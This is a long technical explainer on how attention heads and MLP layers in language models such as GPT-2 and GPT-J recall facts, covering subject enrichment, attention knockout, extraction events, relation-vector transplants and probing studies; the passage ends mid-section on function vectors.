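# How attention heads read facts out of a language model: relation transfer and attribute extraction at the final token

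## What a language model must do to complete a factual sentence

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token, meaning every word or piece of a word, that could come next. Training on large amounts of text leaves many facts in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a short prompt can often retrieve one. For example, GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Researchers call this factual recall, and it has become a common test case in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal computations produce a network's output. The answer is a single token that is easy to check, and it must come from the parameters because it isn't in the prompt.

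The example comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which splits a fact into a subject, a relation and an attribute. Here the subject is Beats Music, the relation is ownership and the attribute is Apple. Every token of the prompt outside the subject's name counts as part of the relation. The attribute is the single token that comes next, which may be only the start of a name, such as "Wash" for "Washington". Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, so their account does not cover failed recall.

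### The residual stream, MLP layers and attention

Suppose for simplicity that each word of the prompt is one token. The model then has five positions: "Beats", "Music", "is", "owned" and "by". "Music" is the last subject token, and "by" is the final token, where the model predicts what comes next.

Each position has its own running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the embedding of the token at that position, a vector that the model learned for that token, and every layer of the network then adds something to it. At position $i$, layer $\ell$ computes

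$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its MLP layer. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each step.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them actively deletes it. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final token by the unembedding, a matrix with one column per vocabulary token. The result is a score for each token, its logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

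An MLP layer multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Many researchers read this as a kind of memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second holds what to add when a pattern is detected. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealised example. In the text "Michael Jordan plays", an attention head first copies the information "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". An MLP layer there combines the two names into one feature for the person and, in response to that feature, adds "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". Real models spread such features over many neurons, but attention still brings the parts of the name together, and the MLP layer still adds what the parameters associate with the whole name.

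Information about the subject can reach the final token only through attention, because an MLP layer takes its input from a single position. If every attention head were removed from a model completing "Beats Music is owned by", the vector at "by" would start as the embedding of "by", and each MLP layer would add something that depends only on that vector. The model would then give the same continuation to every five-token prompt ending in "by". With attention, the information can travel in one step or several. For example, one head could copy it from "Music" to "owned", and a head in a later layer could copy it from "owned" to "by".

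Attention in these models is also causal: a position can attend to itself and to earlier positions, but not to later ones. A mask enforces this by setting the attention score for every later position to minus infinity. The vectors at "Music" therefore can't depend on the words "is owned by" in any layer, and they would be the same if the sentence continued with "was launched in" or "has its headquarters in". The model has to process the subject before the relation is available, so whatever it stores at "Music" has to work for any relation that might follow. This constraint is weaker when the relation comes first, as in "The headquarter of WWE is in", because the subject tokens can then attend to some of the relation's words.

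### What one head adds at the final token

Attention heads work in parallel, and each one adds its own output to the residual stream. For a head $h$ in layer $\ell$, the output at the final token $N$ is

$$\text{head}^{\ell,h}_N = \sum_{i \le N} \alpha^{\ell,h}_{N,i} \; x_i^{\ell-1} \, W_{OV}^{\ell,h}$$

that is, a sum over the final token and all earlier positions of the attention weight times the residual vector times the output-value (OV) matrix. The attention weights are positive and add up to one. They come from the query-key (QK) matrix:

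$$\alpha^{\ell,h}_{N,i} = \text{softmax}_i\!\left( \frac{x_N^{\ell-1} \, W_{QK}^{\ell,h} \, (x_i^{\ell-1})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}} \right)$$

where $d_h$ is the size of the head's internal vectors. The QK matrix decides how strongly the final token attends to each position. The OV matrix decides what the head writes when it attends to a position.

Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable, which limits what a single head can do in factual recall. If a head puts a weight of 0.7 on "Music", its output is mostly $0.7 \, x_{\text{Music}} W_{OV}$. The OV matrix is fixed after training, and the vector at "Music" doesn't depend on the relation. Changing the relation from ownership to launch date therefore changes only the attention weight, which scales the contribution from "Music" but doesn't change its direction. This means one head can't read "Apple" from the subject for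 one question and "2014" for another. Different answers have to come from differences in which heads attend to the subject, what other heads write at the final token, or how the MLP layers process the sum afterwards.

Before attention heads read from the last subject token, the model adds many attributes of the subject to that position, a stage called subject enrichment. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to the vector at this position in each layer of GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion), and took the 50 tokens with the highest scores. They then counted how many of the 50 appeared in a list of uncommon tokens from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50% in both models. For "Joe Montana", the top tokens in GPT-J included "NFL" and "quarterback". In the input embeddings, even the best of a subject's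 separate tokens averaged only 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J. When the researchers cancelled the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers at the last subject token in GPT-2, the share fell by about 88% on average, while cancelling attention instead reduced it by less than 30%. For "Beats Music", one of the larger vectors that GPT-2's MLP layer 20 adds raises the scores of "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod" and "cloud". The measure is loose because it counts any uncommon word that Wikipedia uses near the subject, so many of the counted tokens are associated with the subject but would not pass as facts about it.

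### Measuring what a component does

That experiment rests on *vocabulary projection*, which applies the unembedding to an intermediate vector or a weight matrix to see which tokens it favours. When applied to the residual stream, the method is also called the "logit lens". It can show what the model would predict if it skipped its remaining layers, but not what those layers will do with the vector. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining interpretability tools to non-experts, says the method can mislead because a token that ranks first at layer 10 may be overwritten later, and information that later layers rely on may never appear as a top token. Geva and colleagues add that the projection is an approximation, and a less accurate one in early layers.

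*Direct logit attribution* makes use of the fact that the final vector is a sum. If the vector at the final token is the total of everything that the heads and MLP layers wrote there, plus the original embedding, then each token's logit splits into one share per component. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the share of component $c$ in the logit of token $w$ as

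$$f^c(x) \cdot W_U[:,w]$$

the component's output multiplied by the unembedding column for $w$. For an attention head the share splits again by position, so a researcher can ask how much of the logit for "Apple" came through one head from "Music". Logits matter only relative to each other, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. A head that adds 3.0 to "Apple" and 2.9 to "Google" has hardly helped the model choose between the two, and many studies therefore report differences between logits. Direct logit attribution can show which components push the answer up by themselves, but it misses what a component contributes by way of later layers.

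Apart from probes, the remaining methods change something inside the model and observe the effect on its output. *Ablation* removes a component's output or replaces it with a neutral value, such as zero or an average over many prompts. It can show that the prediction depends on a component, but a small effect doesn't prove that the component contributed nothing. Later components sometimes change their behaviour after an ablation and compensate for the loss, which Ferrando and colleagues describe as self-repair. They also warn that a vector of zeros may be unlike anything the model processes in normal use, so a large effect may partly reflect the unusual input.

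*Activation patching* replaces a vector in one run of a model with a vector from another run of the same model. A researcher might run "YouTube is owned by", save the vector at the last subject token in some layer, and put it in the same place during a run of "Beats Music is owned by". If the answer switches from "Apple" to "Google", the saved vector carried enough information to change it. Activation patching can show that a position in a given layer affects the answer, but it can't show by which route, because the model recomputes everything after the patch. *Path patching* lets the replacement act along only one route, such as from one head straight to the logits, while the other routes keep their original values. It can separate a component's direct effect from its indirect ones, but only for the routes and prompt pairs that the researcher tests.

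Path patching can also check methods that need less compute. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) first estimates each neuron's effect by multiplying its output by the unembedding, then measures the direct effect by path patching. The results differ in magnitude but otherwise agree. This supports the estimates of direct effects on the logits, but neither method measures indirect effects.

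A *linear probe* is a classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal vectors, for example to predict a company's industry from the vector at the last token of its name. It can show that a simple linear function can read the information from the vector, but not that the model uses it. A probe may also do well by memorising which words go with which labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one remedy, a control task with random labels. If the probe does nearly as well on those, its accuracy reflects its capacity to memorise.

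### Information that is present and information that the model uses

Information can be present at one position even when the model cannot use it for a prediction at another. For example, vocabulary projection might well find "Apple" in what GPT-2's last MLP layer adds at "Music". But no attention head comes after that layer, so nothing it adds at "Music" can affect the prediction after "by".

It usually takes an experiment to tell whether a model uses the information in its activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probing found many kinds of information in model activations between 2016 and 2019. This did not show how much of that information the models relied on. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested whether very small models (two layers, one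 head each) used what probes could read from them. The models completed sequences of nested brackets, and to close a bracket correctly, they had to find the most recent one still open. Probes could also read the nesting depth from the residual stream, but removing the directions the probes found did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from the closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random connection.

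However, when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the head's queries and keys in the same paper, they found that the depth and distance directions do help determine where it attends. It was therefore too strong to conclude from the first result that these directions are not used, since the result depended on where the researchers intervened. They also note that nobody has tested whether the pattern holds in larger models.

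Some evidence on a larger model comes from *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026). They took a probe that detects truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model with about nine billion parameters, when the prompt tells the model to answer falsely. They broke the model's activations into separate features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a dense vector as a short list of active features. Then they ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. Two features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both counts flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped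 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. The ordering therefore holds, but the contrast of 27% to 6% is the most favourable version of the result.

If a probe fails to find information in a model's vectors, the information may still be there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at the objects' positions changed the model's count, even though probes could barely read the total from them. In the last layers, probes read the total easily, but replacing the vectors had no effect on the count, perhaps because attention no longer carried information from those positions to the one that produces the answer.

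The same doubt applies to the "Apple" that GPT-2's MLP layer 20 promotes at "Music". It shows that the association is available at the last subject token, twenty-eight layers before the end. The direct way to find out whether the answer depends on it is to block the connection between "Music" and "by" and measure how far the probability of "Apple" falls. Geva and colleagues call this method attention knockout.

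## Blocking attention in GPT-2 and GPT-J: the three-stage account

Attention knockout extends the causal mask $M$, which the model adds to its attention scores to hide later positions. To stop the final token $N$ from attending to an earlier position $c$, Geva and colleagues changed the mask at that one connection, in every head $h$ of a layer:

$$M^{\ell+1,h}_{N,c} = -\infty \quad \text{for all } h$$

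The index is $\ell+1$ because the heads in that layer take the output of layer $\ell$ as input. In "Beats Music is owned by", the final token "by" then receives nothing directly from "Music" in that layer. The MLP layers still process "Music", and "is" and "owned" can still attend to it. The attention weight that "Music" would have received goes to the positions that "by" can still attend to.

If the block covered only one layer, the final token could read the same position one layer later. The researchers therefore blocked several consecutive layers at once, nine in GPT-2 XL (the largest version of GPT-2) and five in GPT-J, a little under a fifth of each model's layers. They moved this window through the model and recorded the relative change in the probability of the answer, so if "Apple" fell from 0.50 to 0.20, that would be a 60% drop. The prompts came from CounterFact, a public collection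 of short factual sentences with the attribute missing. GPT-2 XL had completed 1,209 of them correctly, and GPT-J 1,199.

### When the final token needs each part of the prompt

Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other earlier positions, which stand for the relation in this analysis, lowered it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. The relation's effect came before the subject's in both models, even though GPT-J computes each layer's attention and MLP outputs in parallel and GPT-2 computes them one after the other.

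Within the subject's name, the last token matters most. In GPT-2, the researchers blocked every subject token except one. The prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100% if the last subject token was blocked, but the prediction was usually preserved if that token was the one left open.

The order of the two drops is informative because the final token's vector helps determine where it attends. If information about ownership has already reached "by" when the upper layers begin, the relation can influence, through those layers' QK matrices, which heads attend to "Music" and how strongly. Geva and colleagues describe this as the final token querying the subject. If the order were reversed, the final token would have to take in a mixture of the subject's attributes, and later layers would have to select the relevant one.

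Blocking only early layers gives further support for this interpretation. The final token can still attend to "owned" in every layer above the window, but the probability falls anyway, which suggests that the model needs the relation early and can't make up for the loss later. For the subject, however, a small effect from blocking "Music" in early layers doesn't rule out that the final token normally reads from it there, because it can read the same position again in later layers.

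Two other methods gave similar results. Geva and colleagues multiplied each internal vector by the gradient of the answer's logit to estimate how much that vector contributes to the answer. Across the dataset, the relation's words contributed mainly in the first few layers, while the subject's tokens stayed relevant until about two thirds of the way through the model. *Beyond Importance* (2026) measures how sensitive GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, is to swapping a component's output between prompts. The first MLP layer was sensitive to the relation at the final token. For attention in layer 9, keeping the subject the same across the two prompts reduced the effect of the swap from 0.067 to 0.014, while keeping the relation the same changed it little.

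### Extraction events

The knockout shows that something important travels from "Music" to "by", but not what it is. Geva and colleagues suspected that it was the attribute itself. For each layer they compared two tokens:

$$t^* = \arg\max(\mathbf{p}_N^L), \qquad t' = \arg\max(E\,\mathbf{a}_N^{\ell})$$

Here $t^*$ is the token the model predicts, and $t'$ is the token that ranks first when the unembedding $E$ is applied to $\mathbf{a}_N^{\ell}$, the combined output of layer $\ell$'s attention heads at the final token. If the two match, the layer has an *extraction event*. This test is strict because the predicted token has to rank first among about 50,000 tokens in a single layer's attention output.

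In GPT-2, 68.2% of prompts had an extraction event in at least one attention layer, with an average of 2.15 layers per prompt. For the MLP outputs at the final token, the figures were 31.3% of prompts and 0.38 layers. In GPT-J, 76.7% of prompts had an extraction event in an attention layer and 41% had one in an MLP layer. The attention events occurred in the same upper layers where blocking attention to the subject hurt predictions most.

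The researchers then recounted the attention events while blocking different groups of positions. The table gives the share of prompts that still had at least one event.

| Positions the final token could not attend to | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| All subject tokens | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Last subject token only | 37.7% | 41.1% |
| All non-subject tokens | 31.5% | 45.6% |
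| All non-subject tokens except the final token | 42.1% | 44.4% |
| Final token itself | 39.4% | 46.7% |
| All except the last subject token | 23.5% | 31.3% |
| All except the last subject token and the final token | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| All except the first token | 0% | 0% |

Geva and colleagues conclude that the critical information is at the last subject token and the final token. In GPT-2, the rate was 44.4% when the final token could attend only to those two positions, but 37.7% when only the last subject token was blocked, even though that cuts far fewer connections. In GPT-J the order is reversed (34.8% against 41.1%), so the conclusion has better support in GPT-2.

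The low rates without the non-subject tokens are consistent with the relation selecting the attribute. They are also consistent with some heads promoting plausible answers from the relation's words alone, which is part of the additive mechanism that *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) proposes.

### Is the attribute already on top at the subject?

To check whether attention only copies an answer that already ranks first at the last subject token, Geva and colleagues looked up the attribute's rank in the vocabulary projection of the subject's vector for every extraction event. The average rank was 999.5, compared with 1 in the attention output. A rank near 1,000 is still in the top 2% of the vocabulary, so the attribute is already prominent at the subject, but many tokens rank above it and the attention layer moves it ahead of them. Because the figure is a mean, a few attributes with ranks in the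 tens of thousands could account for much of it.

The researchers also tested whether attribute extraction depends on the subject being enriched. They took the subject's vectors from an early stage (the embeddings, or the output of layer 1, 5, 10 or 20) and had the attention heads in every later layer read those instead of the current ones. With the vectors from layer 5, a head in layer 30 would read "Music" as it stood 25 layers earlier. The substitution lowered the extraction rate in GPT-2 by up to 50%. Doing the same to the non-subject positions had a weaker effect, except with the embeddings, which lowered the rate to 0.05. With the vectors from layer 1, the rate was 0.59, close to the normal 0.68. The subject therefore needs more processing than the relation's words, which are nearly ready after one layer.

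In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) ran a similar test on two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), with 2,000 CounterFact prompts each. They froze the subject's vectors from a given layer upwards and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still gave the right answer. This was layer 4.61 on average in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, though a few facts needed 15 or even 20 layers, and for most facts more than one set of layers could produce the right answer. These averages support early enrichment and suggest that the answer may not depend on all the associated words that GPT-2 keeps adding in its later layers.

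### The account and its scope

From these results Geva and colleagues derive an account with three stages:

- **Subject enrichment.** Early layers, and mainly their MLP layers, add many attributes of the subject to the last subject token.
- **Relation propagation.** Attention carries information from the non-subject positions to the final token, before the final token's critical reading of the subject.
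- **Attribute extraction.** In the upper layers, attention heads at the final token read the last subject token and write the requested attribute. In some cases the head's own weights already link the subject to the attribute.

The account concerns facts stored in the model's parameters. If the prompt states the fact, the information takes another route. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tests prompts that state, for example, that a dog is called Pepper and then ask for its name. Blocking attention from the answer position to "dog" in the question had no effect in any window of layers. Blocking attention to "Pepper" removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt, and only when the window covered layers 23 to 27.

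### Leaks, window sizes and the first token

A knockout cuts only the direct connection, so information about the company can still reach "by" through an intermediate position such as "owned". *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, calls such positions relay tokens. It says a knockout measures what the direct connection adds to the information that arrives through relays.

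Geva and colleagues acknowledge this leakage and give it as their reason for blocking several layers at once. It is a minor problem for the subject result, because it makes the direct connection look less important than it is, and the drop was large anyway. It is more serious for the relation result. When the subject comes first, "is" and "owned" may also pass on information about Beats Music, so the drop of 35% to 45% can't be attributed to the relation alone.

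*From Senses to Decisions* (2026), which applied the knockout to models that process sound and video, found a trade-off in the width of the window. Windows of one or three layers gave shallow, noisy drops because information got around the block, while a window of eleven layers blurred where a pathway ended. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found the same two peaks with windows from 1 to 21 layers, except that blocking the non-subject positions in a single layer made no significant difference, possibly because the model takes in the relation over several layers. Nine-layer windows can locate the stages only roughly.

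Blocking attention to the first token of the prompt lowers the probability substantially, whatever that token is. A common explanation, described in the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), is that a head's attention weights must add up to one, so the head puts its spare weight on the first token when no position is relevant. In a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by", the subject includes the first token, so some of the drop in probability from blocking the subject may have little to do with facts about the company.

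When Geva and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first position left unblocked, the largest drop for the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, the drop from blocking non-subject positions between layers 5 and 20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The peaks stayed in the same order. For prompts that begin with the subject, 40% may be slightly too low, since the final token could still read the first token of the name. But the last row of the table suggests that this token contributes little by itself, because a final token that could attend only to the first position never produced an extraction event.

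### Correct answers that the model may not have recalled

The experiments cover only correct answers, which may not all come from recall. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored her birthplace, or it may be responding to a Swedish-sounding name. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) checked the same 1,209 GPT-2 prompts for such shortcuts and flagged 510. In most of these, the answer was still among the model's ten most likely continuations when a word such as "She" or "It" replaced the subject. In most of the others, the model associated the person's name with the place. About 365 prompts, some of them also flagged, concerned subjects with so few Wikipedia readers that GPT-2 had probably not memorised the fact. Only 478 of the 1,209 prompts looked like exact recall.

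These flags show only that a shortcut was available, and the model may not have used it. A model can store the fact that a person was born in London and also rank "London" highly after "She was born in". To separate these cases, Saynova and colleagues built new prompt sets for exact recall, guesswork, shortcuts and ordinary text without facts, and ran the knockout on each. For exact recall, blocking the subject lowered the probability by 80%, more than in the original experiment, and the non-subject positions mattered less, with an early drop somewhere between 15% and 45%. For guesswork, the drop was larger for the other positions (50%) than for the subject (40%). For shortcut answers about invented names, blocking the subject made no difference.

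Direct reading of the subject therefore looks more important once the doubtful prompts are removed, and part of the original relation effect may have come from guesses. The evidence for exact recall is narrower than it looks, because its 1,322 prompts are different wordings of only 191 facts.

Wrong answers can follow the same route as correct ones. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 factual questions. They blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. If a wrong answer showed a larger change than the average correct one, they classed it as an associated hallucination. For example, a model can give "Chicago" as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often occur together. In Llama this group had 1,406 answers, and interventions at the subject,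 on attention and at the final token affected them in nearly the same layers as correct answers. Cheang and colleagues point out that the attention result partly follows from how they defined the group. This isn't true of the interventions on the subject's and the final token's vectors, which suggest that the three stages describe how a model retrieves an association, whether or not it is true.

### Answers without an attention extraction event

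No attention extraction event occurred in any layer for 31.8% of GPT-2's correct answers and 23.3% of GPT-J's. MLP layers account for a minority of the GPT-2 cases. Geva and colleagues report that among the GPT-2 prompts with an MLP extraction, 10.2% had no attention extraction, which would be about 3% of all prompts. Their wording could also mean 10.2% of all prompts. About 29% of GPT-2's correct answers had no extraction event of either kind under the first reading, and about 22% under the second.

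Some of these may be artifacts of the test. If three attention layers each rank "Apple" second, behind a different word each time, their sum could put it clearly first without any extraction event. The vocabulary projection may also miss an attribute that is present in a form only later layers can use.

Models may also recall facts through a different mechanism. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) studied prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is" in GPT-2 small. In the vocabulary projection at the final token, the country's name became noticeable in layer 9 and the capital overtook it in layer 10. They conclude that attention heads carry "France" to the final token and an MLP layer then moves the prediction towards "Paris", although some heads also write capitals directly. Knockout can't distinguish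 this mechanism from attribute extraction by attention, because blocking "France" would lower the probability of "Paris" in both cases.

The share of extraction done by attention rather than MLP layers also varies between models and languages. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) counted extraction events in the multilingual models XGLM and EuroLLM. Attention did most of the extraction for English prompts, as in GPT-2. MLP layers did most of it for most other languages, often with no earlier extraction by attention.

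### Does the relation always arrive first?

Fierro and colleagues also repeated the knockout. As in GPT-2, the final token depended on the subject mostly in later layers, but the order was less clear. In XGLM the non-subject positions mattered most in early layers and stayed important until the end, while in EuroLLM their importance peaked once early and again late. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) reports the same late dependence on the subject in Mamba models, which replace standard attention with a recurrent state.

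Non-subject positions could have a late effect because they act as relays, or because they include words that have little to do with the relation. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) avoids the second possibility by marking the relation's words by hand instead of counting every non-subject token. In both English and non-English prompts, it found that blocking attention to the relation and blocking attention to the subject each had their main effect in layers 10 to 20. The claim that the subject is read late therefore has wider support than the claim that the relation is read before it.

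Even where the order is clear, as in GPT-2, knockout doesn't show what the non-subject positions contribute. They could contribute the relation itself, or only the broader information that a company name should come next. A more direct test is to take the final token's vector from a prompt about one relation, insert it into a second prompt about a different relation, and see whether the model answers the first prompt's question about the second prompt's subject.

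## The relation at the final token: what is carried there and what it does

Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, ran this test as part of a study of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, two 32-layer models trained to follow instructions. To choose which layers to take the vector from, they first added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the correct answer, and then restored one internal vector at a time. If restoring the final token's vector in some layer raised that probability again, that vector held information about the subject. They repeated the procedure with noise on the relation's words.

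In Mistral, restoring the final token's vector had no effect in layers 0 to 3. In layers 4 to 15 it repaired damage to the relation but not damage to the subject, and from layer 16 it repaired both. In Llama, the relation appeared at layer 9 and the subject at layer 16, as in Mistral. The relation therefore reached the final token before the subject did, as in the knockout experiments on GPT-2. Wang and colleagues proposed that the final token's vectors in the layers between these two points hold the relation without the subject, so moving one into another prompt should change the relation being asked about but keep that prompt's subject.

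### One transplant, step by step

Two of their prompts are "Given milk, the color of this food is" and "Given banana, the height of this food is". A transplant from the first to the second goes as follows:

1. Run the milk prompt and save the vector at the last "is" after every layer.
2. Run the banana prompt, but overwrite the vectors at the last "is" with the saved ones up to a chosen layer, such as layer 12. Every other position stays as it was, so "banana" keeps its own vectors and "height" is still in the prompt.
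3. Let the remaining layers run normally. The attention heads at "is" now start from a vector about the colour of milk, but banana is the only food in the prompt that they can read.

If the model answers "yellow", the vector carried the relation but not information about milk. If it answers "white", the vector also carried information about milk or the finished answer. Overwriting the vector at all twelve layers has the same effect as overwriting it at the twelfth alone, because no other position attends to the final token and each layer starts from the previous layer's output.

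The researchers picked eleven subjects for each of ten relations and paired each subject in the first prompt with each of the other ten in the second. They used only facts the model could already recall. The table gives results for five of the relations. The first figure in each cell is the share of transplants that produced the intended answer ("yellow"), and the second is the share that produced the first prompt's own answer ("white").

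| Relation | Transplant ends in layers 5–8 | Layers 9–17 | Layers 18–32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 7.5% / 0% | 88.3% / 3.5% | 3.3% / 94.1% |
| Country to language | 4.8% / 0% | 85.5% / 4.1% | 2.6% / 97.5% |
| Food to colour | 5.0% / 0% | 84.7% / 5.9% | 2.4% / 93.3% |
| Athlete to sport | 5.6% / 0% | 82.3% / 2.9% | 5.3% / 88.3% |
| Product to company | 8.3% / 0% | 82.3% / 8.5% | 2.9% / 92.9% |

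Across all ten relations, the intended answer appeared in 82.3% to 91.3% of transplants that ended in layers 9 to 17. Transplants that ended in layers 1 to 4 never produced either answer. The middle-layer result is strong evidence that the final token's vector carries information about the relation that also applies to other subjects. It also shows that later layers don't simply take the relation from the prompt again, since the word "height" was available to them throughout. The vector may still contain information about the first subject, but rarely enough to decide the answer.

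Wang and colleagues also gave the model prompts containing only a subject, such as "Given France,", and inserted a saved relation vector at the last position. For most relations, accuracy was close to that of a full prompt. The exceptions included a star's constellation and a company's CEO.

### The relation, or only the kind of answer?

These results leave open whether the vector carries the relation itself or only the kind of answer that should come next. Each of the ten relations has its own kind of answer, so a vector that meant "name a colour" would pass the banana test, because the model could combine it with banana and reach "yellow". Vocabulary projection gives some support to the second possibility. For a prompt about the sport of the baseball player Roberto Clemente, the top twenty tokens at layer 16 in Mistral included "football", "basketball", "tennis" and "cricket", but not "baseball".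 For the capital of France, "city" and "cities" came first, and "Capital" was also on the list.

A better test would use two relations with the same kind of answer, such as a person's mother and a person's spouse. Wang and colleagues come closest to this in a larger experiment on controlled recall. They combined ten subjects of the same type with 100 relations, which gave 1,000 questions such as "What is the currency of Germany?". They then inserted the vector for one target relation, such as capital, and checked whether the model answered "Berlin". At normal strength, the replacement worked in 71.5% to 91.8% of cases, depending on the target relation. Multiplying the vector by 1.5 or 2 raised the success rate by at most 2.3 percentage points.

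The two lowest scores were for superheroes, 71.5% for a hero's true name and 72.5% for a hero's enemy. Both answers are characters' names, so a vector that meant only "name a character" probably wouldn't have scored this well on both. However, civilian names and villains' names are also different kinds of names, and the researchers didn't transplant one of these relations directly over the other.

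The experiment is also easier than its size suggests. Many of the 100 relations, such as "the viscosity of" or "the taste of", make no sense for a country, so there was often no stored fact to compete with the inserted vector. Wang and colleagues compared inserting the vector with adding a correction to the prompt ("Actually, I am asking the capital city"), which worked in only 1.8% to 15.8% of cases. That is surprisingly low for models trained on conversation, and may partly reflect how the researchers scored the replies.

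The stages were less clearly separated when the relation came before the subject, as in "Tell me that the capital of France is". They were not separated at all for grammatical relations such as past tense, where the subject affected the final token from the first layer.

### Reading the relation from what the heads write

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) tested how well linear probes could read the relation from what each attention head writes at the final token. They used three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion. The sentences came from FewRel, a dataset that labels the relation between two names in a sentence. Each model saw a sentence with both names blanked out and had to rewrite it with the blanks filled in. The probes read the heads' outputs just before the second name.

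In the main test, the probe chose among five relations after training on five examples of each, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. With a separate set of features for each head, accuracy reached 91.09% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and was within two points of that in the other models. The attention state without the split into heads gave 86.79%. When the researchers kept only the part of each head's output that came from the last subject token, accuracy was about 65% in all four models. Much of the relation information that the probe can read therefore comes from other positions, as the three-stage account would predict.

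The 65% is harder to interpret. Some relations can be guessed from the subject alone. If the subject is a bridge, for example, the relation is more likely to be the river it crosses than a spouse. In this format the model also processes the whole sentence with blanks before it writes the subject, so the vectors at the subject can depend on the relation's words, unlike in "Beats Music is owned by", where the subject comes first. The advantage of separate heads depends on having several examples. With one example per relation, the probe on separate heads scored 42.75% in the largest Llama, against 58.93% for the attention state as a whole.

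Some relations were much easier to identify than others. With 16 relations to choose from, the probe for the same model had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 99.2% for a star's constellation and 90.7% for a singer's voice type. The score was 47.6% for child, 46.5% for mother, 40.7% for spouse and 39.8% for "part of". The probe did better when a relation had few possible answers. Wikidata, a public database of facts, contains 88 different answers for constellation and over 800,000 for spouse. Precision was also higher when the two names had few other relations connecting them, when the example sentences used similar words, and when the probe relied on fewer heads. Popovič and Färber say their analysis can't separate the possible explanations. They found little sign that the probes mostly matched words, since only 5% to 8% of errors fitted that pattern.

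Another possible explanation is that the probe partly reads the answer. Its features can come from heads in any layer, including heads that write the attribute. If one of them has already written "Scorpius", a probe can predict from that answer alone that the question was about a constellation. This would be easiest for relations with few, distinctive answers, and those relations had the highest scores.

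As with other probes, none of this shows that the model uses the information, and Popovič and Färber say that their attributions explain the probe's decision, not the model's computation. Constellations were the easiest relation for the probe, but they were among those for which Wang and colleagues' inserted vector worked less well. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that a high probe score doesn't guarantee a vector that can be moved to another prompt.

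### Function vectors and task vectors

Before the transplant experiments, researchers had found something similar in few-shot prompts, which show a relation through examples instead of naming it. In "France: Paris; Japan: Tokyo; Poland:", the model has to infer that the answer is a capital. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues looked for the heads that carry this information to the final token. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the task was unclear, replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

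In GPT-J, they chose the ten heads with the largest effect across tasks, out of 448. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,h) \in A} \bar{a}_t^{\,\ell,h}$$

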